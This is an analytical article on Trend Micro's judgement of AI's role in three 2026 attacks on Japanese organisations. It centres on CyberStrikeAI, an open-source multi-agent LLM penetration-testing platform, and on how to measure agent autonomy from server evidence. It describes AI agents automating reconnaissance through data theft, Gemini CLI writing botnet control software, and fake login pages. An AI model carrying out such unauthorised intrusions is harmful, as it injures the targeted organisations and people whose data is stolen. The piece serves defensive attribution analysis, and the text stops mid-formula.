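# How Trend Micro judged the role of AI in the CyberStrikeAI attacks on Japan

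## The attacks on Japan and what it means for AI to drive an attack

On 23 October 2026 the Japanese security company Trend Micro published *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not Only ARTEX"), an analysis of three server environments that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa, researchers at the company's business-security division, TrendAI, judged that AI drove one of the attacks, that a person led another with AI's help, and that AI played only a small part in the third. In the AI-driven attack, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program that uses language models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Data leaks from Japanese web systems were rising steeply when the analysis came out, and many people were already blaming AI.

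### The leaks of autumn 2026

Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, a government regulator, within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary figures, which show fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, more than 200 in July, 303 in September, and 830 in the first sixteen days of October. The total from 1 April to 16 October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole of the previous fiscal year. The leaked records covered about 260 million people, roughly twice the population of Japan, though Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that this total counts many people more than once and leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

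Some of the victims were well-known companies. The car-sharing service Times Car lost data from about 6.6 million member accounts, including images of driving licences, and the railway company JR East lost 1.67 million customer email addresses (Stanciuc, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, 2026). On 9 October the government told ministries, local authorities and companies to strengthen their defences. Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters, spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". On 6 November the government announced an emergency package with provisions for AI and for cyber rescue teams (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026).

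People blamed AI partly because of the pace of the attacks. Yutaka Sejiyama of the Macnica Security Research Center, who tracks publicly disclosed leaks, had counted 25 in Japan by 9 October, which put the month on course for more than 70. "Judging from the circumstances, there is no doubt that AI is being extensively used," Sejiyama said in News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*, adding that the attackers were probably using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

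Sejiyama's claim may well be right, but a rising count is weak evidence for it. A newly published flaw in a widely used product, or a criminal group turning its attention to Japan, could produce the same rise. One attack can also produce many reports, because a breach at a cloud supplier can expose the data of many customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that attackers hit KARTE, a service of the company Plaid, on 13 November, and that about 2,200 companies suffered data breaches as a result. The article also gives a private research firm's count of 237 breach cases for November, 52 of them through outside providers. (That count and the commission's 830 come from different surveys, so the lower number doesn't show a fall.) None of these totals shows how a particular attacker got in or what software chose the steps.

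Chen and Matsukawa had a different kind of evidence, the attackers' own working files. Trend Micro partly agreed with the popular view, because its researchers had confirmed cases of AI being used against Japanese organisations. They added that how attackers used AI varied considerably between cases, and that attackers still got in mainly through outdated systems exposed to the internet and configuration mistakes.

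### Stages, scripts and agents

An intrusion usually runs through a series of stages. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out what systems an organisation has on the internet and what software they run. The attacker then looks for a weakness, such as an outdated program or an unchanged default password, and tests whether it is real, which is called validation activity. An organisation can be tested without losing anything, so being tested does not by itself make it a victim. Entry happens when the attacker uses the weakness to get inside. The attacker then sets up command and control, a concealed channel for sending orders to the captured machine, and usually some way to keep access if the owner restarts it or changes a password. The last stage is theft, the copying out of data. In practice the stages repeat, because an attacker who has just got into one machine will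 want to know what else is on the network, which requires more reconnaissance.

Long before language models existed, attackers automated parts of this with scripts, which are lists of steps that their author fixed in advance. A script might go through 500 addresses, check which version of a program each server runs, and list the outdated ones. It can have branches (if the server responds, record the response; if it doesn't, move on), but the author has to foresee every branch.

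An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps with software tools, using each result to choose the next step. Suppose one of those 500 servers returns an error page in Japanese that names a product the script's author had never heard of. The script records a failure and goes on to the next address. An agent can read the page, look up the product, choose a suitable test, and use the result to decide what to do next. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) draws a similar line in its grading of autonomy, placing a hard-coded task at level zero, below any degree of autonomy.

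Investigators can easily mistake a script for an agent. A script can probe thousands of machines overnight and write a neat, identical report on each, so speed and uniformity aren't good evidence of an agent. Better evidence is a step that depends on interpreting the last result in a way nobody had programmed. An attack can also involve both, as when an agent writes a script and leaves it to run ten thousand times. The script then carries out nearly every step after a single choice by the agent.

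For longer jobs, developers put agents inside an agent harness, software that gives the agents their roles, tools and memory and passes work between them. One agent might only do reconnaissance and pass its findings to another that tests for weaknesses, while a coordinating agent decides which of them works next. A harness also contains plenty of fixed code. If that code makes testing always follow reconnaissance, the developer chose that order, not an agent or the attacker who downloaded the harness.

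CyberStrikeAI is a penetration-testing tool, a type of software that security staff use to find and prove weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission. The software works equally well without that permission, so attackers can use such tools against anyone. ARTEX, named in the title of the TrendAI analysis, is a different autonomous penetration-testing tool, which other security firms had linked to attacks on Japanese and South Korean organisations.

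Chen and Matsukawa examined three attack servers, which are server environments from which attackers work. The servers held tools and scripts for reconnaissance and attack, lists of targets, results, logs and command histories. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes all three as exposed. This material is valuable because a victim sees only the requests that reach its own machines, whereas an attack server may also hold the tool that sent them, the attacker's instructions to that tool, and traces of other targets.

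### TrendAI's three labels

Trend Micro calls the cases A, B and C and gives each a label with a short gloss.

| Case | Label | AI's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI-driven | An agent harness carries the whole workflow |
| B | AI-assisted | A person leads, and uses AI to plan and to build tools |
| C | Limited AI assistance | AI's traces appear only in the making of tools |

The Hacker News reports no evidence so far that the cases share an operator, and nobody has established which AI models the attackers used. The cases also cannot account for the whole wave of leaks. The activity in case A fell within a short period in October, months after the commission's figures began to climb. TrendAI counted validation activity involving at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, while the commission received 830 reports of leaks in sixteen days of the same month.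 Case A is good evidence that somebody was running an AI harness against Japan, but poor evidence of how many other attackers were doing so.

The three labels don't quite form a scale from more AI to less, because their descriptions use different measures. The description of case A is about how much of the workflow the software covers, that of case B is about who leads, and that of case C is about where investigators found traces. An attack can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

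### Three questions inside "how much did AI drive it?"

The most natural measure of AI's part in an attack is its action share, the fraction of the attack's individual steps that AI carried out. AI's decision share is the fraction it made of the choices that mattered, such as whom to attack, what to take and when to stop. An investigator could also ask the counterfactual question of whether the attack would have succeeded without AI.

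Here is an invented example; no real case supplied the numbers. An attacker runs a harness against a handful of companies. The logs show 1,000 commands, of which the agents issued 960 and the attacker typed 40. An investigator goes through the whole operation and identifies ten consequential choices. The attacker made seven of them:

- which country to attack
- which industry
- which companies to put on the list
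- whether to go from testing a weakness to actual entry
- whether to keep access afterwards
- which data to copy
- when to stop

The agents made the other three: which suspected weakness to test first, what to try after a failed attempt, and which machine to move to once inside. So

action share = 960 / 1,000 = 96%

decision share = 3 / 10 = 30%

AI carried out 96% of the attack, but a person picked the victims, ordered the break-in and chose what to steal.

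Both numbers depend on how the investigator counts. Suppose that 800 of the agents' 960 commands were near-identical probes that a person would have launched with a single line. If that batch counts as one step, the agents took 161 of 201 steps, and the action share falls to 80% although nothing about the attack has changed. Decision share is even less reliable, because somebody has to judge which choices were consequential. If the investigator treats country, industry and company list as a single decision about targets, the attacker made five of the eight choices, and AI's share rises from 30% to 37.5%. Probably no way of counting avoids this problem entirely, but an investigator can at least state the unit and use the same one for every case being compared.

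Attack servers also hold better evidence of the steps in an attack than of the decisions behind them. A command leaves a line in a history file, but the decision to target Japanese companies may leave nothing, or only a target list that either a person or an agent could have compiled. Other decisions, such as the order of stages, were made by neither the attacker nor the AI, because the harness's developer fixed them in the code. An investigator who credits AI with every decision the attacker didn't visibly make will therefore tend to overestimate AI's share of the decisions.

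Neither AI's share of the actions nor its share of the decisions shows whether an attack would have succeeded without AI. In the invented example, the way into one company might have been a factory-set password on a server open to the internet. A person with an ordinary scanning script would very likely have found it, so that break-in would have succeeded without AI, despite the 96% share. In a different attack, a person might type 990 of 1,000 commands and make nine of the ten decisions, but depend on a tool for an unusual device that a language model wrote and the person could not have written. AI's action share would be 1% and its decision share 10%, yet the attack could not have happened without AI.

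One way to express this is to take the chance that the attack succeeds with AI and subtract the chance that the same attacker succeeds without it. For the factory-set password that might be 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and for the unusual device 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 (invented numbers again). The chance of success without AI is hard to estimate because nobody observes that case. The estimate should be for an attacker who still has scripts, scanners and ready-made attack tools, because comparing an agent with a person working by hand would credit AI with benefits that ordinary automation already provided.

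The answer also depends on whether the question is about one target or a whole campaign. Suppose a scan finds thousands of systems that might be open to attack, each has to be checked individually, and one in a hundred is open. A person who checks 20 a week can expect one success about every five weeks, while agents that check 2,000 a week can expect 20 successes a week. The person could have broken into any one of those 20 systems if they had happened to check it, but could not have carried out the whole campaign.

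TrendAI takes a similar view of its findings. In a passage quoted by The Hacker News, it says that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce and that the work is still a matter of "looking for unlocked doors", but that attackers can now try thousands at once. If so, AI greatly increases the number of systems an attacker tries but has little effect on whether an attack on a given vulnerable system succeeds. That seems plausible, though scripts could already test thousands of systems for one known fault. Agents presumably add the ability to examine each odd result individually. Measuring the gain would require comparing campaigns of this sort with what a competent attacker achieves using scripts alone.

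### Where the labels fall on a scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded how people and machines divide work for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation for cars are a similar scale. Several competing scales now exist for AI agents, and they can use the same term differently. On one scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the AI is a "consultant" that does substantive work, but only when a person calls on it. On another, the user is the consultant, and the agent takes the initiative.

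The scale that includes the user as consultant comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after the user's role.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
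- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or similar, or wants a consequential action signed off.
- Level 5, observer: the agent makes all the decisions, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off.

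This is mostly a scale of decision share. As the level rises, choices pass from the user to the agent, regardless of who types the commands. Level 4 is awkward because a user who approves every consequential action has formally made every consequential choice, but may not have thought of any of them. Feng and colleagues also worry about users who approve without paying attention. In the invented example, a decision share of 30% would be fair if the attacker came up with those seven choices, but much too low if the attacker only clicked "yes" to seven proposals.

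TrendAI's labels do not match these levels neatly. "AI-driven" mainly describes action share. If a harness carries the workflow from reconnaissance to theft, software is performing most of the steps. That fits level 3, 4 or 5, since the operator might be answering the agents' questions all day, approving each entry, or asleep. The label leaves decision share open, and the gloss does not include any claim that AI chose the victims.

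The label "AI-assisted" bears most directly on decision share, because it is defined as having a person in the lead. It fits level 1 or 2, depending on how the AI helped with planning. If the attacker made the plan and asked a model for advice along the way, the attack was at level 1. If a model drafted the plan and the attacker edited it, the attack was at level 2, and some of the consequential choices may have begun as the model's suggestions. The action share could still vary widely under this label, because a person can lead an attack while typing nearly all of the commands or hardly any.

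The scale barely applies to "limited AI assistance". If AI only helped write the tools, then the server ran scripts during the attack, with no agent at work. AI's action share and decision share in the intrusion would both be about zero, and level 1 would describe only the earlier writing of the tools. This label depends more than the others on the absence of traces, but an attacker who consulted a chatbot on a separate laptop would leave the same files on the attack server as one who never did.

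None of the three labels establishes whether the attackers could have done the same thing without AI. The tool-writing in case C could in principle have been indispensable, and a patient person with scripts might have been able to do everything the harness did in case A.

Another difficulty in applying a scale like this to an attack is deciding who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another agent. The harness in case A has 44 agents, most of which presumably take their orders from other software. One of these agents could work at level 5 in relation to the coordinating agent that gave it a task, while the coordinating agent consults the human attacker at every step. Counting highly autonomous agents would then make the attack look more autonomous than it was. The relationship that matters for the label is the one between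 the person and the harness as a whole.

The other difficulty is that Feng and colleagues grade how an agent is meant to work, while an investigator wants to know how somebody actually used it. They separate autonomy from capability because even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every step. To find an agent's level, they propose running it on set tasks, first with no help and then with increasing help from a standby user until it reaches a chosen success rate. An investigator could try something similar with a copy of CyberStrikeAI in a laboratory. This would show the least involvement the tool needs, but an attacker might well have been more involved. Feng and colleagues note that reading the code can give a first estimate of autonomy but misses the interaction between user and agent. Records of that interaction would be better evidence for a particular attack,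 because they would show what instructions the operator typed, which proposals the operator approved or turned down, and how long the agents carried on in between.

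## The CyberStrikeAI server and why it was judged AI-driven

The files that Chen and Matsukawa found on the three attack servers varied considerably in polish, according to Trend Micro. Some resembled the work of an experienced operator, and the other extreme was an agent platform that automated the whole process, including command and control. Such files are good evidence of which tools an attacker had and what those tools recorded, but weaker evidence of what happened to the victims, because a tool can log a success that the victim's own records would contradict.

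When The Hacker News covered the analysis on 27 October, it was still unclear how far the attacks had spread beyond the known targets. Questions about the AI models and any link between the operators also remained open.

### Who made CyberStrikeAI

In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for malicious activity, traces the program to a developer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ and first put the code online on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru judges that Ed1s0nZ has some ties to the Chinese government. In December 2025 the developer submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a security firm that reportedly works for the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. In January 2026 a mention of an award from a national vulnerability database, which the ministry oversees, appeared on Ed1s0nZ's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub.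 The mention later disappeared, and Team Cymru suspects that the developer was trying to hide the connection.

None of this identifies the attacker in case A, since anyone can download an open-source program. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running the program, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. It detected them by the identifying banner that the program shows to whoever connects. The banner shows only that the program is running, so some of the installations may have belonged to security staff testing their own systems, although one of the 21 addresses had contacted FortiGate firewalls in an earlier attack campaign. The developer's background is a reason to expect many Chinese-speaking users, as Team Cymru does, but it is weak evidence about any particular user.

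### How it divides the work

*CyberStrikeAI*, Ed1s0nZ's public description page for the project, presents the program as a platform for authorised security testing. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a series of actions that can draw on more than a hundred security tools. Many are well-known scanners that are much older than language models. The user must connect an outside model, such as GPT, Claude or DeepSeek, before first using the platform.

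CyberStrikeAI can run a single agent or several. For several agents, the user picks one of three arrangements:

- A coordinating agent breaks the job into tasks and gives them to specialist agents.
- A planning agent writes a list of steps, an executing agent carries them out, and the plan changes in the light of the results.
- A supervising agent passes control to one specialist at a time and decides when the job is finished.

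Each specialist agent is mostly a short text file containing its name, purpose and instructions, which a language model reads and follows. The same model can serve every agent, so adding an agent can be as simple as writing another file. A separate system of roles, more than twelve of them ready-made according to the page, changes the instructions and can limit which tools are available for a given kind of test.

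CyberStrikeAI's settings determine how much the user takes part. Users can make the agents wait for approval before using a tool, and can list tools that need no approval. They can also queue tasks and leave the platform to work through them in order, each as a separate conversation with its own status and history. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user of the same copy of CyberStrikeAI could be an approver at one time and an observer at another, so finding the program on a server doesn't show how autonomously it worked there.

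According to Ed1s0nZ, CyberStrikeAI also stores every conversation and tool use in a database, from which the user can replay an attack step by step. A server that has run the platform should normally hold the kind of evidence that would settle most of the questions about case A, unless somebody has deleted it.

This makes it a little odd that TrendAI could not say which models the attackers used. The model's name is one of the settings, so a complete copy of the server would usually include it. Perhaps TrendAI's copy was incomplete, or the operator sent requests through an intermediary service that uses its own names for models. The remark about models also covers all three cases, so TrendAI may have seen a name in case A and not trusted it.

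### Nineteen reports in one format

In case A the operator divided the work among the 44 agents, which together covered every stage from reconnaissance to theft and also wrote reports. TrendAI placed 16 of the 19 tested organisations in Japan. The other three may be in Taiwan or Hong Kong, where the same operator also targeted organisations. Nineteen is a minimum, because a server can hold internet addresses that investigators can't match to an owner.

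TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), a Japanese press account, adds that the platform could generate input forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A fake login page is a copy of a real one, made to trick people into entering their passwords.

The most specific evidence that The Hacker News passes on is about paperwork. Each of the 19 organisations had a report in the same format, together with an index of evidence. TrendAI read these as "outputs of a structured process run by the platform" and contrasted them with the ad hoc notes an operator might leave. To get from there to the label "AI-driven", a reader has to accept four claims:

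1. A single process produced all the reports.
2. That process belonged to CyberStrikeAI.
3. Agents, and not a person at the keyboard, were choosing the steps in that process.
4. The agents carried the whole workflow, from reconnaissance to theft.

The first claim is close to certain, because people taking notes on 19 companies over a few days don't produce 19 documents with the same headings in the same order unless they are filling in a template. The other three claims need more support, and each has at least one other possible interpretation.

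### Other ways to read the same files

Orderly records alone can't distinguish the AI-driven case from the others. Ordinary scanners also write uniform reports, often with the server's raw response attached as proof, so an index of evidence needn't come from an agent. Skilled people can keep equally orderly records. TrendAI's researchers saw only a small role for AI in case C, but they described its operator as having "established practices for automation and evidence management".

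The presence of CyberStrikeAI on the server partly answers this objection. If its normal workflow produced the reports, a language model was probably involved somewhere, because the platform needs one to work. But that workflow also includes a lot of conventional software. An agent may have only started a conventional scanner, after which fixed code put the results into a template. The reports could have the same format if a model had instead examined each target and reasoned about what it found, but their contents might reveal the difference. For example, a report might explain an unusual error message on one company's server and describe a test that the agent devised because of it.

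An agent in CyberStrikeAI is a file of instructions, so the 44 agents may be closer to 44 job descriptions for one worker than to a team of 44 hackers. Some may never have run. The user can switch the platform to single-agent mode, which leaves dozens of specialist files unused, and even a coordinating agent might call on the same five specialists every time. An investigator could check by counting how many different agents appear in the stored conversations. It would also help to know how many of the 44 came with the download. The operator would have added any others, which would be evidence of effort by a person, possibly with a chatbot's help.

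More generally, a function that someone has configured is not yet a function that someone has used. Here is how the parts of case A compare on that point, going by the accounts in The Hacker News and TECH+:

| Part of the attack | What the accounts report | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reports and evidence indexes for at least 19 organisations | Strong |
| Reconnaissance | A stage of the automated workflow | Good, because validation depends on its results |
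| The 44 agents | The work was divided among them | Some, but none on how many took part |
| Entry, command and control, keeping access, theft | Stages of the automated workflow | Weak, with no stolen data described |
| Japanese forms and fake login pages | A function of the platform | None |

The fourth row matters most for the label. The Hacker News describes the data stolen in one of the case B intrusions, but for case A it mentions only validation activity. A report on an organisation doesn't mean that the platform found a weakness there. CyberStrikeAI lets users mark a finding as open, confirmed, fixed or a false positive, so a target's file could contain only findings that were never confirmed or were false positives. The operator may have broken into several of the 19, and TrendAI may have withheld the details to protect the victims. On the published facts, the claim that AI carried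 out the whole workflow is well supported for the early stages, but for the later ones it mostly describes the platform's design.

Ed1s0nZ's list of the platform's highlights doesn't include a function for fake login pages. The operator may have added it, although it could also have come with a later version. If the operator added it, somebody had Japan in mind before the agents started work.

The target list also suggests that a person was involved. At least 16 of the 19 organisations were in Japan, which would not have happened if the software had been picking companies from the whole internet. Something restricted the search, and the simplest explanation is that a person told the agents where to look. That person could have given a one-sentence instruction, or may also have drawn up the list by hand, read every report as it came in, and decided which companies to revisit. Approvals given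 inside the platform would probably leave a record there, but decisions made in person or in a phone chat with an accomplice would not.

### Weak signs and strong signs

One way to compare these pieces of evidence is the likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the explanation is true) / P(evidence, if the rival is true)

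A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence favours the explanation. Multiplying the odds that seemed right beforehand by the ratio gives the updated odds.

The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose that if agents chose most of the steps in case A, the reports would be uniform 95% of the time. TrendAI contrasted the uniform reports with an operator's ad hoc notes. An operator working that way might produce uniform reports 5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. That is fairly strong evidence against the ad hoc explanation, and TrendAI was right to dismiss it.

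Few people would have defended that idea, but two other explanations are more serious. One is that scripts and ordinary scanners did the work, with no model choosing the steps. The other is that a person used CyberStrikeAI but directed it step by step. The table compares how these two and the AI-driven explanation account for the uniform reports and for a log in which a model changes its approach after an unexpected result.

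| Chance of finding the evidence (invented) | Agents chose most steps | Scripts and scanners only | Person directed each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reports | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Log of a model changing course | 70% | 1% | 35% |

Against scripts and scanners, the uniform reports have a ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. This is weak evidence, which should move someone who began at even odds from 50% to about 61%. The log has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.01 = 70, which should move the same person from 50% to almost 99%. Someone who began at four to one against would end up at about 95%. The log gets only 70% in the first column because an operator might have deleted it, and 1% in the second because investigators occasionally misread a file.

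The reports and the log are both weak evidence against the rival explanation that a person directed each step. The reports have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, since the platform would print the same template whoever was in charge. The log's ratio is only 2, because a model can react to an error message within a step that a person ordered. Ruling out a person's direction is harder than showing that a model made choices, and it requires other evidence, such as a record of the agents working for six hours and moving through several stages without instruction or approval. If such a record had a 60% chance of turning up under the AI-driven explanation and a 2% chance under the rival, the ratio would be 30.

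Ratios can be multiplied together only when each new piece of evidence would still be informative once the earlier ones are known. The 19 reports don't meet this condition, because once the first two or three have revealed a template, the rest are what anybody would expect, with or without AI. Multiplying the ratio of 1.6 by itself 19 times, which gives about 6,000, would therefore overstate the evidence. The evidence index probably adds little for the same reason, since the process that wrote the reports likely compiled the index too.

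TrendAI already uses a similar approach to decide which group is behind an attack. Its *Threat Attribution Framework* sets out standardised scores for evidence, tests for bias, and a provisional stage before a group gets its final name. A comparable published score for how much AI took part would let readers see whether TrendAI gave the uniform reports too much weight or based its label on other material.

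The AI-driven label may well rest on other material, since the three servers between them held logs and command histories, and Chen and Matsukawa presumably read those from case A before choosing it. The Hacker News reports one sign that is at least moderately strong, a working copy of an agent platform whose outputs match real organisations. Its account has no example of an agent changing course after a result, no figure for how long the agents ran without instructions, and nothing about what the operator approved or refused. CyberStrikeAI is supposed to record these things automatically.

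Trend Micro published that kind of evidence about another attacker in *侵害までわずか6分* ("Only Six Minutes to Compromise"). Its researchers obtained 200 session logs in which a Russian-speaking criminal worked with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The criminal described the goals in everyday Russian, and the AI designed, wrote, installed and debugged the software that controlled a network of hijacked computers. The researchers worked out from the logs that the attacker personally did 11% of the work and that the AI offered unrequested improvements on 59 occasions. Such suggestions are very hard to explain as the output of a script. With similar logs from case A, TrendAI could have given a figure for the agents' share of the work instead of a label.

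### The headlines

TrendAI's English edition is titled *Not Only ARTEX: The Different Levels AI is Used in Attacks Targeting Japan*. On *Deep Research*, a web page that introduces its research, TrendAI sums up the three cases as automation of the whole process, support for planning, and help with making tools. Most of the press coverage reported only the first.

The Hacker News headline, "CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets", presents the program as the attacker and leaves out the person who installed it. The article's opening sentence calls AI a key element of all three attacks, but TrendAI found that it played only a small part in case C. *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations* (Jungco, 2026) goes further by suggesting, with the word "target", that the agents selected the victims, which no published evidence supports. According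 to TECH+'s headline, the 44 agents automated everything from reconnaissance to the theft of information. This fairly describes what the platform was set up to do, but a reader could easily take it to mean that agents had stolen information from 19 organisations.

Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, came closer to TrendAI's meaning. The headline describes hackers using AI, and the summary says that AI helps them work at a larger scale while old systems and weak security remain the key.

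Security firms share the blame with journalists. "AI-driven" is TrendAI's own phrase, and most people will take it to mean that AI was in charge. Other security firms have made stronger claims. Four days before TrendAI published its analysis, the Japanese company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae announced in a headline that it had confirmed AI as the source of many of the recent intrusions. The post, GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), is based on a handful of attack servers, although the government was receiving hundreds of leak reports that month.

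### What Trend Micro has to sell

Trend Micro sells security software and services, so it benefits when companies worry about new kinds of attack. The web page with the analysis also advertises webinars, including one on the recent leaks and recommended countermeasures. Two months earlier, Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), a review of threats in the first half of the year, argued that autonomous AI had already made "machine-speed" attacks a reality and that defenders needed machine-speed measures. A finding that 44 agents were attacking Japan fits that message well.

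TrendAI judged only one of the three attacks to be AI-driven. It concluded that people had led the other two, and told readers that attackers were still getting in through the same weaknesses as before. TrendAI's *Deep Research* page states that nobody has yet confirmed a case in which AI created a new type of cybercrime, and that criminals are instead doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. A company that only wanted to frighten its customers about AI would have been unlikely to publish any of this, so it counts in favour of the researchers' good faith.

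It counts for less than it might, because advice about old weaknesses can also help Trend Micro sell its services. The company's website offers businesses a free diagnosis of their security risks, and readers who have just learned that attackers are trying thousands of poorly secured systems are likely customers. This commercial interest is probably a bigger problem for the choice of cases than for the labels. TrendAI decided which servers to write about, so one AI-driven case out of three doesn't show how common such attacks are.

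## The two attacks judged to be led by people

TrendAI judged that people led cases B and C, with AI helping with planning and tool-making in case B and only with tool-making in case C. These judgements are harder to check than the one about CyberStrikeAI, because neither is based on an agent platform whose workings anyone can look up. Both judgements depend heavily on what the attackers' files would have looked like if AI had done more.

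### Case B: a search for cheap computing capacity

Case B lasted 24 days in August and September 2026. According to The Hacker News, the attacker was looking for AI workflow platforms and inference services. A workflow platform connects models to an organisation's other software, so that a model can, for example, read incoming email and update a customer database. An inference service runs trained models for its customers and returns the answers. The attacker apparently wanted large amounts of inference capacity at low cost, which in practice means running models at somebody else's expense.

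Attackers have many such targets to try. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the whole public internet, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. The most common product was n8n, a workflow platform that stores the credentials for the systems it connects. Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers and could read the version number on 89% of them. Of those, 76%, or about 77,000 servers, were running a release with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable, and the attacker in case B may have been after other products.

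In the break-in that The Hacker News describes in most detail, the attacker got into a geographic information system, a server that stores and displays maps. The server was open to the internet and still had its default username and password. The attacker took land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data.

Land records don't provide inference capacity. Perhaps the attacker found the server while scanning for something else and took what was there, or perhaps the campaign had a second aim. Windows credentials are useful for almost any purpose because they may give access to other machines on the same network. The server had a default password, so the attacker didn't need AI to get in, though a model could have helped them find the server or recognise what it was.

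The attacker's interest in inference capacity is slightly at odds with the "AI-assisted" label. An ordinary subscription would be enough for someone who asks a model for a plan and a few scripts. Large amounts of capacity are useful for running many agents at once or for selling stolen access. If the attacker wanted to run agents, case B may have been preparation for something more like case A.

The Hacker News reports that TrendAI based its reading of the campaign on the campaign's "infrastructure and artifacts", but it does not link particular files to the person or to the model. Trend Micro's explanation of the label mentions planning as well as tool-making, so the evidence of the model's help presumably included plans as well as programs. The evidence that a person was in charge probably came from the command histories and the general state of the servers, some of which Chen and Matsukawa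 described as "workspaces used largely by hand by skilled operators".

### Case C: ten months of attacks on network devices

TrendAI estimates that the attacker in case C ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. The targets were WebLogic servers, which run large business applications, and edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. An edge device sits between an organisation's own network and the internet. Examples are a router and a VPN gateway, through which staff connect from home. (Yamaha is best known abroad for its pianos, but its routers are common in Japanese offices.)

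The attacker relied on published vulnerabilities, on the devices' own management functions, and on credentials in configuration files. A file copied from one device may contain the password to another, so one break-in can lead to more. The Hacker News calls the attacks opportunistic, meaning that the attacker struck whatever exposed VPN devices and WebLogic servers they found. The attacker was also looking outside Japan, and had lists of WebLogic servers that included organisations in the UK, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

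TrendAI called this operator experienced and noted an established habit of automating work, so the operator could lead the attack without typing every step. In opportunistic campaigns, the operator typically sets a rule, such as trying every exposed device of a certain model, and a script applies it to thousands of addresses. The person makes nearly all of the decisions even though the script carries out most of the actions.

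### What a command history can prove

On the servers that attackers usually rent, the command history is a text file where the shell, the program that accepts typed commands, saves each line. Many systems don't save the time of each command unless the owner turns that setting on. The shell also normally saves only commands from an interactive session, the kind a person opens to type in. An agent often runs its commands in the background, where the shell saves nothing, so its work may appear only in its own log. If the history contains only one person's commands, that person may have done everything, or an agent may have done some of the work and somebody deleted its log.

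Some details suggest that a person is typing the commands. People misspell commands and correct them, list the same folder twice because they have forgotten what was in it, and stop to sleep. Commands that a model wrote tend to be long and free of typing errors, and sometimes include an explanatory comment or a placeholder where the target's name should be. These signs are not conclusive, because experienced operators paste long commands from their notes, and an agent waiting for approval can sit idle all night.

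Suppose misspelt commands appear in 80% of command histories typed by a person and 2% of those typed by an agent (invented numbers). A misspelt command would then be strong evidence that a person was typing, with a likelihood ratio of 40. But an investigator also needs to distinguish a person who worked out the attack from one who typed whatever a chatbot suggested. Both would misspell commands about equally often, so the ratio would be about 1 and the misspellings would barely help to tell them apart.

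Robert McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, has warned defenders that their adversary "may not be a person typing commands, but a system executing a plan", SMBtech reports. He was talking about agents, but a person could also type the commands to carry out a plan written by a model.

### Help that leaves no trace

If the attacker in case C had spent months getting advice from a chatbot in a browser on another machine, TrendAI could have missed it even after searching every file in the case.

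Attackers' conversations with AI sometimes end up on their servers. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held the AI messages, stolen credentials and 46 builds of the program that encrypts victims' files. So finding no AI conversations on a server is some evidence that the attacker had none, though it is unclear how strong that evidence is.

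Let q be the chance that an attacker who takes a model's advice during an attack leaves a trace of it that investigators find on the server. Assume also that an attacker who takes no advice never leaves such a trace. Then

odds of advice after finding no trace = odds beforehand × (1 − q)

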